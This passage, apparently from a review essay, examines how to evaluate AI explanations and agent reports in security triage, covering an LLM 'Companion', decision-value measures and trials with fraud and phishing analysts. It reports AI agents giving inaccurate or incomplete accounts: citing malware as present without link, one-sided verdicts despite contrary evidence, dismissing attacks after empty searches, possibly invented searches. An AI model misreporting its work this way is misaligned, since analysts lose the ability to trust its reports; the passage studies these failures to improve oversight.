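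This local knowledge is a good reason to think that any one tunnel alert is probably harmless. But it applies equally to every tunnel alert, so analysts cannot use it to identify a tunnel that an attacker set up. The study did not establish whether all 15 were harmless. The analyst could make her reason verifiable by adding how many earlier tunnel alerts the SOC had investigated and how many had proved harmless. Analysts also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from 26 reports that they closed as benign, so a colleague who reads one of these reports later cannot see that there was any doubt.

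High reuse does not mean that the reports were correct, because an analyst who filed a false draft unchanged would also have a reuse score of about 100%. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and analysts saw the Companion's verdict before reaching their own. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it, and managers limited access to experienced staff, who were less likely to miss its errors. The results come from one university, and the researchers who built the tool also evaluated it.

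The claim that the Companion saved 30% to 50% of analysts' time is weak for a similar reason. It relies on analysts' own estimates of the time saved and of how long tickets took by hand. One analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That could mean the tool is useful or that the analyst relies on it too much, and there is no way to tell which from the study.

### Selective evidence

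A screenshot can show that a lookup happened and what it returned, but not that the result is relevant. In one ticket, the alert's reference section linked to a page about known malware. The Companion looked up that malware's hash and reported the malware as though it were on the computer under investigation, although nothing connected the two. An analyst who checked only whether the malware was real would have missed the error.

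Relevant evidence can also mislead if it is incomplete. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it concludes that the film was terrible. For the Lisbon login, a report might correctly cite the unusual country, the unregistered device and the unfamiliar network but leave out the employee's travel booking. An analyst could then confirm every claim in the report and still lock out a legitimate employee.

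Suppose 80 of every 100 logins with those three features are attacks, and the company's booking system contains a matching trip for 90% of the harmless logins and 1% of the attacks. The chance of an attack then depends on the result of the agent's search for a booking.

| Search for a travel booking | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Found a matching trip | 4% |
| Found no matching trip | 98% |
| Failed because the booking system was down | 80% |
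| Never took place | 80% |

A report that does not mention bookings fits all four rows, so the analyst cannot tell whether the chance is 4% or 98%.

An agent may reach a one-sided verdict even when it has contrary evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 27 claims for which the correct answer was that the evidence conflicted. In 18 of those cases, its own list included evidence against its verdict. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. A reader could have noticed this problem only by seeing the lists as well as the verdicts.

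### A record of searches

Agents can also misread a search that finds nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on 1,247 recorded alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The study compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. With ReAct, in which the agent alternates between reasoning and searching, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches found no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something. The Companion has the same basic design as ReAct.

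In 1,148 investigations across the five methods, the agent found no records and dismissed the alert. In 211 of these (18%), the alert came from an attack. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole set, so these dismissals were no safer than closing alerts at random. Newer models may do better, but an analyst who reads "no suspicious activity found" still needs to know where the agent looked.

Tsegai and colleagues built a system that keeps such a record. The system can add entries but not overwrite them. It records gaps in the evidence and distinguishes searches that found nothing from searches that failed. To close an alert, it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five methods, and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts.

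The record may not have caused the improvement, because the system also uses separate agents to challenge and judge each verdict, and the researchers did not test it without the record. A version without those two agents did almost as well on a sample of 300 alerts, which means much of the improvement came from something else. The researchers have not yet tested whether analysts find the record useful.

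A record of the system's searches could help operators spot those that were too narrow. In a second set of alerts, the system missed one attack because it searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's activity. The search found only the original alert, and all three of the system's agents accepted that as sufficient. An analyst at the university caught a similar mistake after seeing a screenshot with no results, which was empty because the Companion had searched only one type of log. A useful entry therefore includes the source, the exact query, the period it covered and the result.

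Software outside the language model should record each lookup, since a model could invent a search as easily as it could invent a result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for every lookup. If an agent claims five results and the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch. It can also flag lookups that the agent made but left out of its answer.

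Searches that an agent never made are harder to detect. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks a claim that an agent used a tool against the events cited for that claim, but it checks every recorded call when the claim is that the agent did not use a tool. Even with a complete log, an analyst cannot tell which missing searches matter unless someone has decided in advance what a proper investigation includes. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) similarly says that evaluating agents requires "a committed set against which omissions are visible".

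For travel alerts, a SOC could require the agent to search travel bookings, the device register, recent password resets and the company's own network routes. The report would mark each one as found, empty, failed or not tried. An analyst can read "Travel bookings: not tried" in a second and know what to check next. The list could also name things the agent cannot look up, such as how often students use tunnels. It will not include a source that nobody thought of, and analysts will stop reading it if it grows too long.

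To test whether operators notice omissions, testers could take past alerts that a single record showed to be harmless, and remove only that record from each report. Asking operators to confirm each claim will not test this, because a report can leave out a record and still make only true claims. Some operators would also get the list of searches, and testers would count how many in each group looked for the missing record. The test should include complete reports too, because an operator who distrusts every report would find the missing records but save no time.

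## Measuring what an explanation adds to a decision

An analyst can confirm every claim in a report and still make the decision she would have made without it. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo and colleagues presented a framework for measuring an explanation's value by how much it can improve decisions. They want anyone who proposes a new kind of explanation to name the decision it should help with.

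### The parts of a decision

The framework comes from statistical decision theory. Applied to the queue of 1,000 alerts, it has five parts:

- The state is the fact the operator doesn't know: whether the alert is an attack or harmless.
- The actions are the choices open to her: investigate or close.
- The utility scores each action in each state. As before, an investigation costs 1 and a missed attack costs 10.
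- The signals are everything she can see, such as the record, the score and any explanation. Her own first judgement also counts as a signal.
- The frequencies describe how often signals and states occur together. For example, 64 of the 200 high-band alerts are attacks.

An ideal decision-maker knows all these frequencies. When she sees a signal *v*, she uses Bayes' theorem to find the probability of each state, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. With signals *V*, her average result is:

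R(*V*) = average over *v* of [ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) given *v* ) ]

Here *a* is the action, *s* the state, *u* the utility and E the expected value. Without signals, she has to take the same action on every alert:

R(nothing) = max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) )

Nobody decides like this ideal decision-maker, but she is a useful benchmark because nobody with only the same signals can do better on average. In the example, her loss is 800 without the score, when she closes every alert, and 360 with it, when she investigates only alerts in the high band.

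### Three measures of value

The theoretical value is the most that the signals could be worth to anyone who would otherwise take the best fixed action:

theoretical value = R(signals) − R(nothing)

In the example, the theoretical value is 800 − 360 = 440, assuming that the record contains nothing useful to the operator beyond the band. If every alert had the same 8% chance of being an attack, whatever its signals, the theoretical value would be zero. Researchers could skip the user trial, because nothing about an individual alert would help anyone decide.

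An operator who half trusts the score investigates half of the high-band alerts, chosen more or less at random, and no others. She finds 32 attacks in 100 investigations and misses 48, so her total loss is 100 + 480 = 580.

The human-complementary value is what the signals could add to the information already in her decisions:

human-complementary value = R(her decisions and the signals) − R(her decisions)

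For the second term, the ideal decision-maker sees only which alerts the operator investigated and which the operator closed. Attacks make up 32% of the investigated alerts and about 5% of the closed ones, so she follows the operator's choices, and her loss is 580. If she also sees the bands, her loss is 360.

The behavioural value is what happens when real people get the explanation:

behavioural value = average utility with the explanation − average utility without it

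Suppose an explanation leads the operator to investigate 80% of the high-band alerts instead of half. She then investigates 160 alerts and finds about 51 attacks, and her cost falls to 448.

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal use of the signals with the best fixed action | 800 − 360 = 440 |
| Human-complementary | Ideal use of her decisions and the signals with ideal use of her decisions alone | 580 − 360 = 220 |
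| Behavioural | The operator with the explanation and without it | 580 − 448 = 132 |

The explanation therefore achieves 60% of the possible gain (132 of 220), not counting the time it takes to read. If the gain is measured in hours and the operator spends eight minutes reading the explanation for each of the 1,000 alerts, she loses 133 hours, slightly more than the 132 gained.

Guo and colleagues estimated the first two measures for people guessing house prices. Knowing the year a house was built, its number of bedrooms and its building material reduced an ideal estimator's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the estimator already had people's guesses, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points, so the guesses must have contained much of the same information.

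The behavioural value can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretical value. For example, an operator who investigates every alert incurs a loss of 1,000, which is worse than closing them all. An explanation that got her to investigate only the high band would reduce that loss by 640, more than the theoretical value of 440.

The framework recommends a trial with people only if the theoretical and human-complementary values are both high. Requiring a high human-complementary value can rule out an explanation that would have helped. Suppose an operator believes the vendor's exaggerated labels of 90% and 30%, so she investigates every alert. If testers record her probabilities, the human-complementary value is zero, because those probabilities already separate the two bands. An explanation that corrected them could still save her 640. If testers record only her actions, which are the same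 for every alert, the value is 440. The human-complementary value measures how much an explanation adds to what testers record, so it can miss the benefit of helping an operator make better use of information she already has.

### Why a chart adds nothing for an ideal user

Suppose a detector makes a prediction *ŷ* from an input *x*, and software produces an explanation *z* from those two things alone, so that *z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*). Guo and colleagues prove that *z* is worthless to an ideal user who already has *x* and *ŷ*. Informally:

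1. Take any rule for choosing an action from *x*, *ŷ* and *z*.
2. Wherever the rule uses *z*, substitute *E*(*x*, *ŷ*). The new rule chooses the same actions but needs only *x* and *ŷ*.
3. The best rule without the explanation is therefore at least as good as the best rule with it.
4. The explanation cannot make an ideal user worse off, because she can ignore it.

So R(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = R(*x*, *ŷ*). A SHAP chart is one such explanation, because the software calculates it from the login and a fixed detector. A LIME chart also depends on random sampling, but the sampling is unrelated to whether the login is an attack, so it adds no information either.

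The same argument would imply that the detector is worthless, since its score is a function of the login record. An ideal user already knows how often each kind of record belongs to an attack, so they don't need a detector. A SOC buys a detector because its analysts don't know this, so the proof is a poor reason to stop showing them charts.

The proof also assumes that the user has every input the detector used. An analyst who sees only the score could learn something about the login from a chart. An explanation can also add a fact from outside the detector, such as a travel booking. In the earlier booking example, where 80 of every 100 suspicious logins were attacks, an ideal user without the bookings investigates all 100, which takes 100 hours. With the bookings, she closes the 19 or so logins that have a matching trip without investigating them, and misses an average of 0.8 attacks. Her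 total, including the hours counted for missed attacks, falls to about 89, so the bookings save even an ideal user about 11 hours per 100 logins.

### Why a person may still gain

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker whom a chart could help. The first is misinformed, meaning she takes in the evidence only imprecisely, like an analyst who skims a long record. She may find the chart easier to use than the record. The second has accurate beliefs but chooses inconsistently because she is short of time or attention. She may benefit from comparing the highlighted features with her own understanding of the case, as described earlier.

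Both need some prior knowledge. Someone with no idea how logins relate to attacks has nothing to compare the chart with, and needs a direct statement such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often do not count such probabilities as explanations.

*Beyond the Black Box* uses a mathematical model to predict how explanations affect a person with limited attention. In the model, a little explanation saves effort without changing accuracy. More explanation improves accuracy by reducing over-reliance, but it also increases under-reliance. It can also require more effort when the person is short of time, the task is complex and she doubts the system's quality. An analyst with a full queue and a detector she distrusts is in that position. These are theoretical predictions, and a SOC would need to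 time its own analysts to find out whether they hold.

### Hotel reviews and beer reviews

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two older experiments. The first comes from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Participants recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was right 87% of the time. Some saw only the model's label. Others also saw a heatmap that shaded either the ten words with the most weight in the model or ten random words.

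In the reanalysis, the real heatmaps had a behavioural value of 0.10, meaning they raised accuracy by ten percentage points over the label alone. The random heatmaps raised it by seven points, so most of the benefit did not depend on which words the heatmap highlighted.

Heatmaps probably improved accuracy because people accepted the model's label more often when it came with any heatmap, even a random one. People were only 51% accurate when they worked alone, so agreeing more often with an 87% accurate model would improve their results. With random heatmaps, they agreed with the model on 73.4% of reviews. Someone who agreed on a randomly chosen 73.4% of reviews and disagreed on the rest would be right 67% of the time, compared with the 61.9% that people achieved with the label alone. With real heatmaps, the agreement rate was 78.7%. The same calculation then gives 71%, close to the 72.5%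 that participants achieved.

These figures also imply that people with real heatmaps accepted about 79% of the model's correct labels and about 74% of its wrong ones, so the heatmap did little to help them tell the two apart. People shown a short statement that the model was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time, slightly more often than people shown the heatmap. Even people falsely told that the model was 50% accurate did better than people who saw the label alone, because they still followed the model more often.

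In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and the model was about as accurate as they were. Guo and colleagues found behavioural values near zero for the explanations in this task. On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw only the model's label and confidence, compared with 82% without the model and the model's own 84%. They were 88% accurate when the words behind the model's label were also highlighted. Phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not help significantly either.

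People could still have done better, because the researchers had chosen unambiguous reviews that a careful reader could get right. On the beer reviews, the highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The difference between the two experiments matters for any SOC that tests explanations. If the detector is much better than the analysts at a task, anything that makes the analysts agree with it more often will seem valuable. A trial should therefore include a group that sees meaningless explanations, as Lai and Tan's did. If the real explanations do no better, a plain instruction to trust the detector might work just as well, and would be easier to withdraw if the detector got worse.

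The estimates of what an ideal user could achieve are less certain than the behavioural values. Almost every review is unique, so an ideal user who had memorised the data would seem to get everything right. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar reviews and checked that a rule based on half the data worked almost as well on the rest. But participants read the full reviews, which may contain information that the groups lose, so a person could in theory beat the ideal user. The researchers recognise this and recommend showing people the grouped versions in future trials. In a SOC, that would mean testing analysts on simplified alerts, which would make the trial less like their work.

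### Pointing out what people have missed

The human-complementary value can also help researchers design explanations. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both were about equally accurate.

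Some participants saw a SHAP chart, and others saw the same chart with highlights on the features through which the AI added the most information beyond people's own guesses. The researchers identified these features using guesses they had collected earlier from other people.

With the six-fact AI, people's average error fell by 6.94 percentage points when they saw the highlighted chart, 5.88 with the ordinary chart and 5.96 with no chart. The ordinary chart was no better than no chart, while the highlighted chart reduced error by about one point more than either. With the four-fact AI, the highlighted chart reduced error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across all three displays, which suggests that highlights may do harm when the AI has little to add.

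The researchers built the missing information into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. A SOC would first have to find out what its analysts overlook. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea by training language models to explain useful signals in a text that the decision-maker has not used. For an alert, that might be a line that analysts tend to skip in a long log.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also measured how much useful information people take from an AI when they judge whether videos are deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value. People's own judgements contained about 15%, which rose to about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions. They would have done better by copying the AI, so a better way of presenting its predictions could have helped them a lot.

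### An audit without a human auditor

The framework can also apply to a person auditing a model. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random to continue the text. The auditor had to decide whether that model's training data was toxic, and scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

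The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable pattern in the text. The auditor saw the text either alone or with short descriptions of the one to five most important features. The proof about charts does not apply here, because the features come from inside the model that the auditor is trying to identify. The explanations could therefore help even an ideal auditor.

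A language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of the human auditor, so the "behavioural" value in this test describes the model's behaviour rather than a person's. Qwen3-14B had also written the feature descriptions, and it may understand its own wording better than a person would. Only the prompt with features began by telling Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst, so the features may not account for all of the difference in its answers.

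Hullman herself has warned about this kind of substitution. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of language models with the human participants of 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, and they tended to overestimate effect sizes. Hullman and colleagues accept simulated participants for exploring ideas, but conclude that agreement with people in one setting cannot rule out systematic bias in another. The audit shows how researchers could apply the framework to a model's internals, but it is not evidence that sparse autoencoders help human auditors.

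### Unknown outcomes

The framework requires the true state of each case, which a SOC often doesn't have. If the software records every closed alert as harmless, the operator in the example appears to miss no threats. Her recorded cost is then 100 without the explanation and 160 with it, so the explanation's actual gain of 132 is recorded as a loss of 60.

One of Guo and colleagues' examples suggests a way around this. A doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy, and skipping it earns the same score whether or not the patient is ill, because nobody finds out. A SOC could similarly award 10 points for each attack found and deduct 1 for each investigation. In the SOC example, the explanation leads to 60 more investigations and an average of 19.2 more attacks found, a net gain of 192 − 60 = 132 points. This total is correct even though nobody knows how many attacks the operator missed.

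This comparison works only if the groups with and without the explanation get similar queues, and if investigations reach the right answer. It cannot show how much better an ideal user would have done, because nobody has checked the alerts that both groups closed. To find out, the SOC would need to investigate a random sample of closed alerts or stage attacks. Guo and colleagues used blood tests to decide which patients had heart trouble in their work on chest X-rays, but a SOC has no comparable test for a closed alert.

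### Disputed costs

Two managers may disagree about whether to count a missed attack as a loss of 5 hours or 40. Changing the loss moves the threshold for investigating, so it also changes the value of an explanation. Guo and colleagues address this by comparing explanations at every possible threshold. If one explanation is at least as useful to an ideal user as another at every threshold, it is at least as useful whatever the losses. Often one will be better at low thresholds and the other at high ones, and the managers will still have to agree on the size of the loss.

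The paper also proposes using the lowest theoretical value across all thresholds. Taken literally, this is zero in the example, because at some thresholds the bands don't affect what an ideal user does. She closes every alert if missing an attack is as bad as losing less than about 3 hours, and investigates every alert if it is as bad as losing more than 50.

The approach becomes useful once the managers agree on a range for the cost. For any cost between 5 and 40 hours, the bands save an ideal user at least 120 hours, and the explanation saves the operator at least 36. Both managers could then support the explanation without agreeing on an exact cost.

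### Knowledge that nobody recorded

Analysts know things that are not in the data, such as which students use tunnels or who is at a conference this week. To capture this knowledge, Guo and colleagues treat people's decisions as a signal, assuming that what people know will eventually show in what they decide. This can work, as in the chest X-ray data, where radiologists' written reports and the predictions of five AI models each contained useful information that the other lacked.

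But a SOC may record only "investigated" or "closed", and an analyst who closes an alert because she knows the employee is travelling leaves the same record as one who closes it because she is tired. An operator may also recall what she knows only when she sees the explanation. Suppose 30 of the harmless high-band alerts involve employees whom the operator knows to be abroad, and she remembers this only when a chart highlights the country. She closes those 30 and investigates the other 170 high-band alerts, for a total loss of 170 + 160 = 330, less than the "ideal" 360. Her earlier decisions did not reflect this knowledge, so the human-complementary value would not have included it. A trial with real operators would detect the gain, which is a good reason not to rule one out on the two earlier checks alone in a SOC where local knowledge matters.

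### Explanations for audit and appeal

An explanation may be worth having even if it never changes the analyst's decision, because auditors and employees who want to appeal a lockout need explanations too. Guo and colleagues' approach can treat each use as a separate decision with its own actions and utilities. An auditor's utility, for example, could depend on finding cases in which the SOC broke its own rules. The same explanation might then have no value for the analyst but considerable value for the auditor.

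In their example of an appeal, a rejected loan applicant uses an explanation to find changes that would alter the model's prediction, and her utility is high if the new prediction is close to the one she wants. Applied to the Lisbon login, the same utility would reward the employee for learning how to look normal to the detector, and a thief could earn the same score. The employee wants the company to recognise that the login was hers, so her appeal requires a different utility.

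Some purposes of an explanation are hard to score. One reader of Hullman's article pointed out that a radiologist who is liable for mistakes may reasonably refuse to rely on a system she can't review. An explanation could persuade her to use it, even if her decisions were somewhat worse than with an unexplained version. Another reader imagined an AI that correctly advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol in protest. The explanation made her decision worse as measured by regret, but it gave her information she had good reason to want.

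Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the specified decision leaves out something people care about. The paper leaves such cases to future work. Until that work is done, a company that believes it owes the locked-out employee an explanation has to justify that belief on grounds other than decision value.

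## Experiments with operators

Few researchers have tested explanations by having operators decide with and without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation in 2017, and Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, use the same three:

- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody uses the explanation. A computer calculates one of its properties, as in the deletion and stability tests.
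- In human-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation for a simplified task, such as solving mazes or guessing incomes.
- In application-grounded evaluation, real operators do their real task on real data, and researchers score them by the goals of that task.

Even with real operators, an experiment must isolate what the explanation adds. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better when they had a model's prediction with a SHAP explanation than when they had neither. None of them saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone may account for all of the improvement.

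### Substitutes for the task

A common simplified task is to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. This is a reasonable test of whether an explanation describes the model, and Hase and Potts trained models on a version of it. But an analyst never has to predict the detector's score, because it is on her screen. A longer 2022 version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's success at predicting the model's output did not indicate whether the explanations helped them with the real task.

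Asking people whether they found an explanation useful is even easier, but Buçinca and colleagues found that these ratings did not predict performance either. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that explanations can persuade people to trust a biased model. Operators usually can't say how they would have decided without an explanation, even if they know whether they liked it.

### Two trials with the same fraud analysts

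Two trials at one large online retailer show how much the design of an experiment matters. A model scores each purchase's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the rest. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first trial with three professional analysts (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021). Amarasinghe and colleagues designed the second, with the same three analysts, to be closer to normal work.

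| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraud | 50% | 15%, as in live work |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Purchases per arm | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Explanations | LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter | The same three, plus random and irrelevant features |
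| Measures | Accuracy and time | Money lost and time |

Each explanation listed six features, shown in red if they raised the risk score and green if they lowered it. TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for decision trees.

In the first trial, analysts were 62% accurate when they saw only the details of the purchase. When they also saw the model's score, they decided about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell to 51%, hardly better than chance. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%.

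Half the purchases in the experiment were fraudulent, an artificially high share that probably contributed to these poor results. The analysts were used to approving most purchases, and they did so here too. With the score alone, they missed 75% of the fraud.

In their 2021 paper on the first trial, Jesus and colleagues report that accuracy was higher with each explanation than with the score alone, but that none of the differences was significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues incorrectly write that the trial found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from the explanations. The two trials' results on explanations therefore differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. The results differ more clearly for the score, which lowered accuracy in the first trial and raised it in the second.

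### Measuring money lost

Accuracy treats a $5 mistake like a $5,000 one, and a blocked customer like a successful thief. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer, which they call Percent Dollar Regret. If *B* is the value of the legitimate purchases that analysts block, *A* the value of the fraud they approve and *L* the value of all legitimate purchases:

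money lost = [ (β + δλ)·*B* + α·*A* ] / [ (1 + λ)·*L* ]

Here β = 0.5 is the chance that a blocked customer gives up on the purchase, and δ = 0.1 is the chance that the customer never returns. Future sales to a customer are worth λ = 3 times the present purchase, and approving a fraud costs α = 3 times its value. The paper lists α as −3, but the formula makes sense only with +3, which also roughly fits the published results.

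With these values, blocking an honest $100 purchase costs an average of $80: half of the $100 sale plus a tenth of the $300 in future sales. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 purchases of $100 each, of which three are fraudulent. The 17 honest ones are worth $6,800 in present and future sales. If she approves one fraud and blocks two honest customers, she loses $460, or 6.8% of that value. At these costs, she should block a purchase when its chance of being fraud is above about 21% (80/380).

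The measure counts every escalated purchase as a correct decision and adds ten minutes to the time. It does not establish whether senior analysts are always right.

| What analysts saw | Money lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
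| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The trial found no evidence that the explanations added value. None significantly changed the amount of money lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. Random features from the model's list and irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the network address, did about as well as real explanations.

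The table also shows why accuracy is a bad measure here. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, more accurate than the analysts were with any display. But if all purchases had the same value, approving them all would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, a larger loss than any in the table.

The score saved 28 seconds per purchase, mostly because analysts escalated less. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases, and each takes ten minutes, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Whether the retailer gained that time depends on whether the purchases analysts stopped escalating needed a second look.

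Analysts felt more confident with the explanations, even though their decisions were no better. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the display with the highest losses. In the first trial, LIME was the explanation they liked least. A SOC that chose an explanation by asking analysts could have reached opposite conclusions about LIME from the two trials.

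### What the trials could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size. Jesus and colleagues chose 300 purchases per explanation to have a 90% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in accuracy, with a 10% risk of a false positive. The largest difference they saw between an explanation and the score alone was under 9 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about nine times as many purchases.

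The second trial had more purchases but few frauds. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 purchases include about 75 frauds. Analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone and about 29 with each real explanation. That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, the explanations did considerable harm. Each arm would need about 380 frauds, or more than 2,500 purchases, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 49% to 39% in the share of frauds caught, at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers calculated power only for decision time, so readers cannot tell how large a change in money lost the trial would probably have detected. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but not against a modest one.

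The order of the displays is another weakness. Analysts saw the purchase details first, then the score, then each explanation in turn. The random and irrelevant features came last, when analysts may have already learned to ignore explanations. In interviews after the trial, one analyst described skipping explanations that made no sense, while another read and double-checked them. Some seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would at work, which may account for part of the delay.

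The trial also covered only purchases with low-confidence scores. An explanation might help more when a high-confidence score is wrong, but this retailer's analysts rarely see such scores.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are two ways to fail, and each needs its own measure:

over-reliance = wrong outputs that operators accept / all wrong outputs

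under-reliance = correct outputs that operators reject / all correct outputs

A single accuracy figure can hide large changes in how often operators accept wrong verdicts and reject correct ones. How operators would have decided alone also matters, because an operator who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake without it.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured both kinds of error with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, five of which were malicious. One group saw a Microsoft agent's verdicts and could open a short rationale for each. A control group worked without the agent. A third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had ordered them.

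The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. For each analyst, he changed one correct "malicious" verdict to "not malicious", with a rationale borrowed from a similar harmless email, and one correct "not malicious" verdict to "malicious". He told the group with the agent that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were correct, which was true of the emails they saw.

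| Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent who reached the same verdict | Control analysts who reached it unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. The agent did much more harm when it wrongly called an email harmless. Analysts missed 46% of these malicious emails, compared with 17% for analysts working alone, so the agent caused about 29 percentage points of the misses.

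Accepting the agent's reassurance was still worthwhile under the trial's scoring. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. Across the 19 harmless emails that the agent labelled correctly, analysts' improvement from 65% to 86% correct gained them about 4 points each. The extra missed malicious emails lost them about 1.2 points each. But if missing a malicious email were more than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, accepting the reassurance would be a net loss. Measuring the two errors separately lets each SOC weight them according to its own priorities.

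Bono concludes that companies should close the agent's "not malicious" verdicts automatically, since analysts mostly agree with them. This would save time, but analysts would no longer catch the 54% of the agent's misses that they caught in the trial. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial also does not isolate the effect of the rationales from that of the verdicts, because the same group received both.

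### Probabilities and written explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues, compares several ways of displaying an AI's answers by how people respond when the answers are right and when they are wrong. In the experiment mentioned earlier, 100 students each attempted ten hard visual puzzles, choosing the picture that completed a pattern. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 saw an AI's answer in one of four displays. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

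The researchers define error recovery as rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and choosing the right one. This is stricter than avoiding over-reliance, because someone can reject the AI's answer and pick another wrong one. The earlier figures of 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities are error recovery rates. But the difference across the four displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the paper's current version reports the probability display's higher rate only as a descriptive result. Each group faced only 80 wrong answers, and the researchers had done no power analysis beforehand. The explanation and probability groups also saw answers from different AI models, so they faced different mistakes.

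Even if the difference is real, it does not make probabilities the better display everywhere. People accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers with written explanations and 75.8% with probabilities. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then:

people's accuracy = *a* × agreement with correct answers + (1 − *a*) × error recovery

With an AI that is right 60% of the time, this gives 57.0% for written explanations and 60.5% for probabilities. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, written explanations would score higher than probabilities once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

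A separate study by Cohen and colleagues found the opposite. In it, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, after seeing answers from ChatGPT-5, which were again right on six of ten. Written explanations by the AI led to the most error recovery (47.5%, against 35.0% with probabilities). Students who saw explanations were 72.5% accurate, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 47.0% for students who saw probabilities. The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy in this study, so one of them is probably a copying error.

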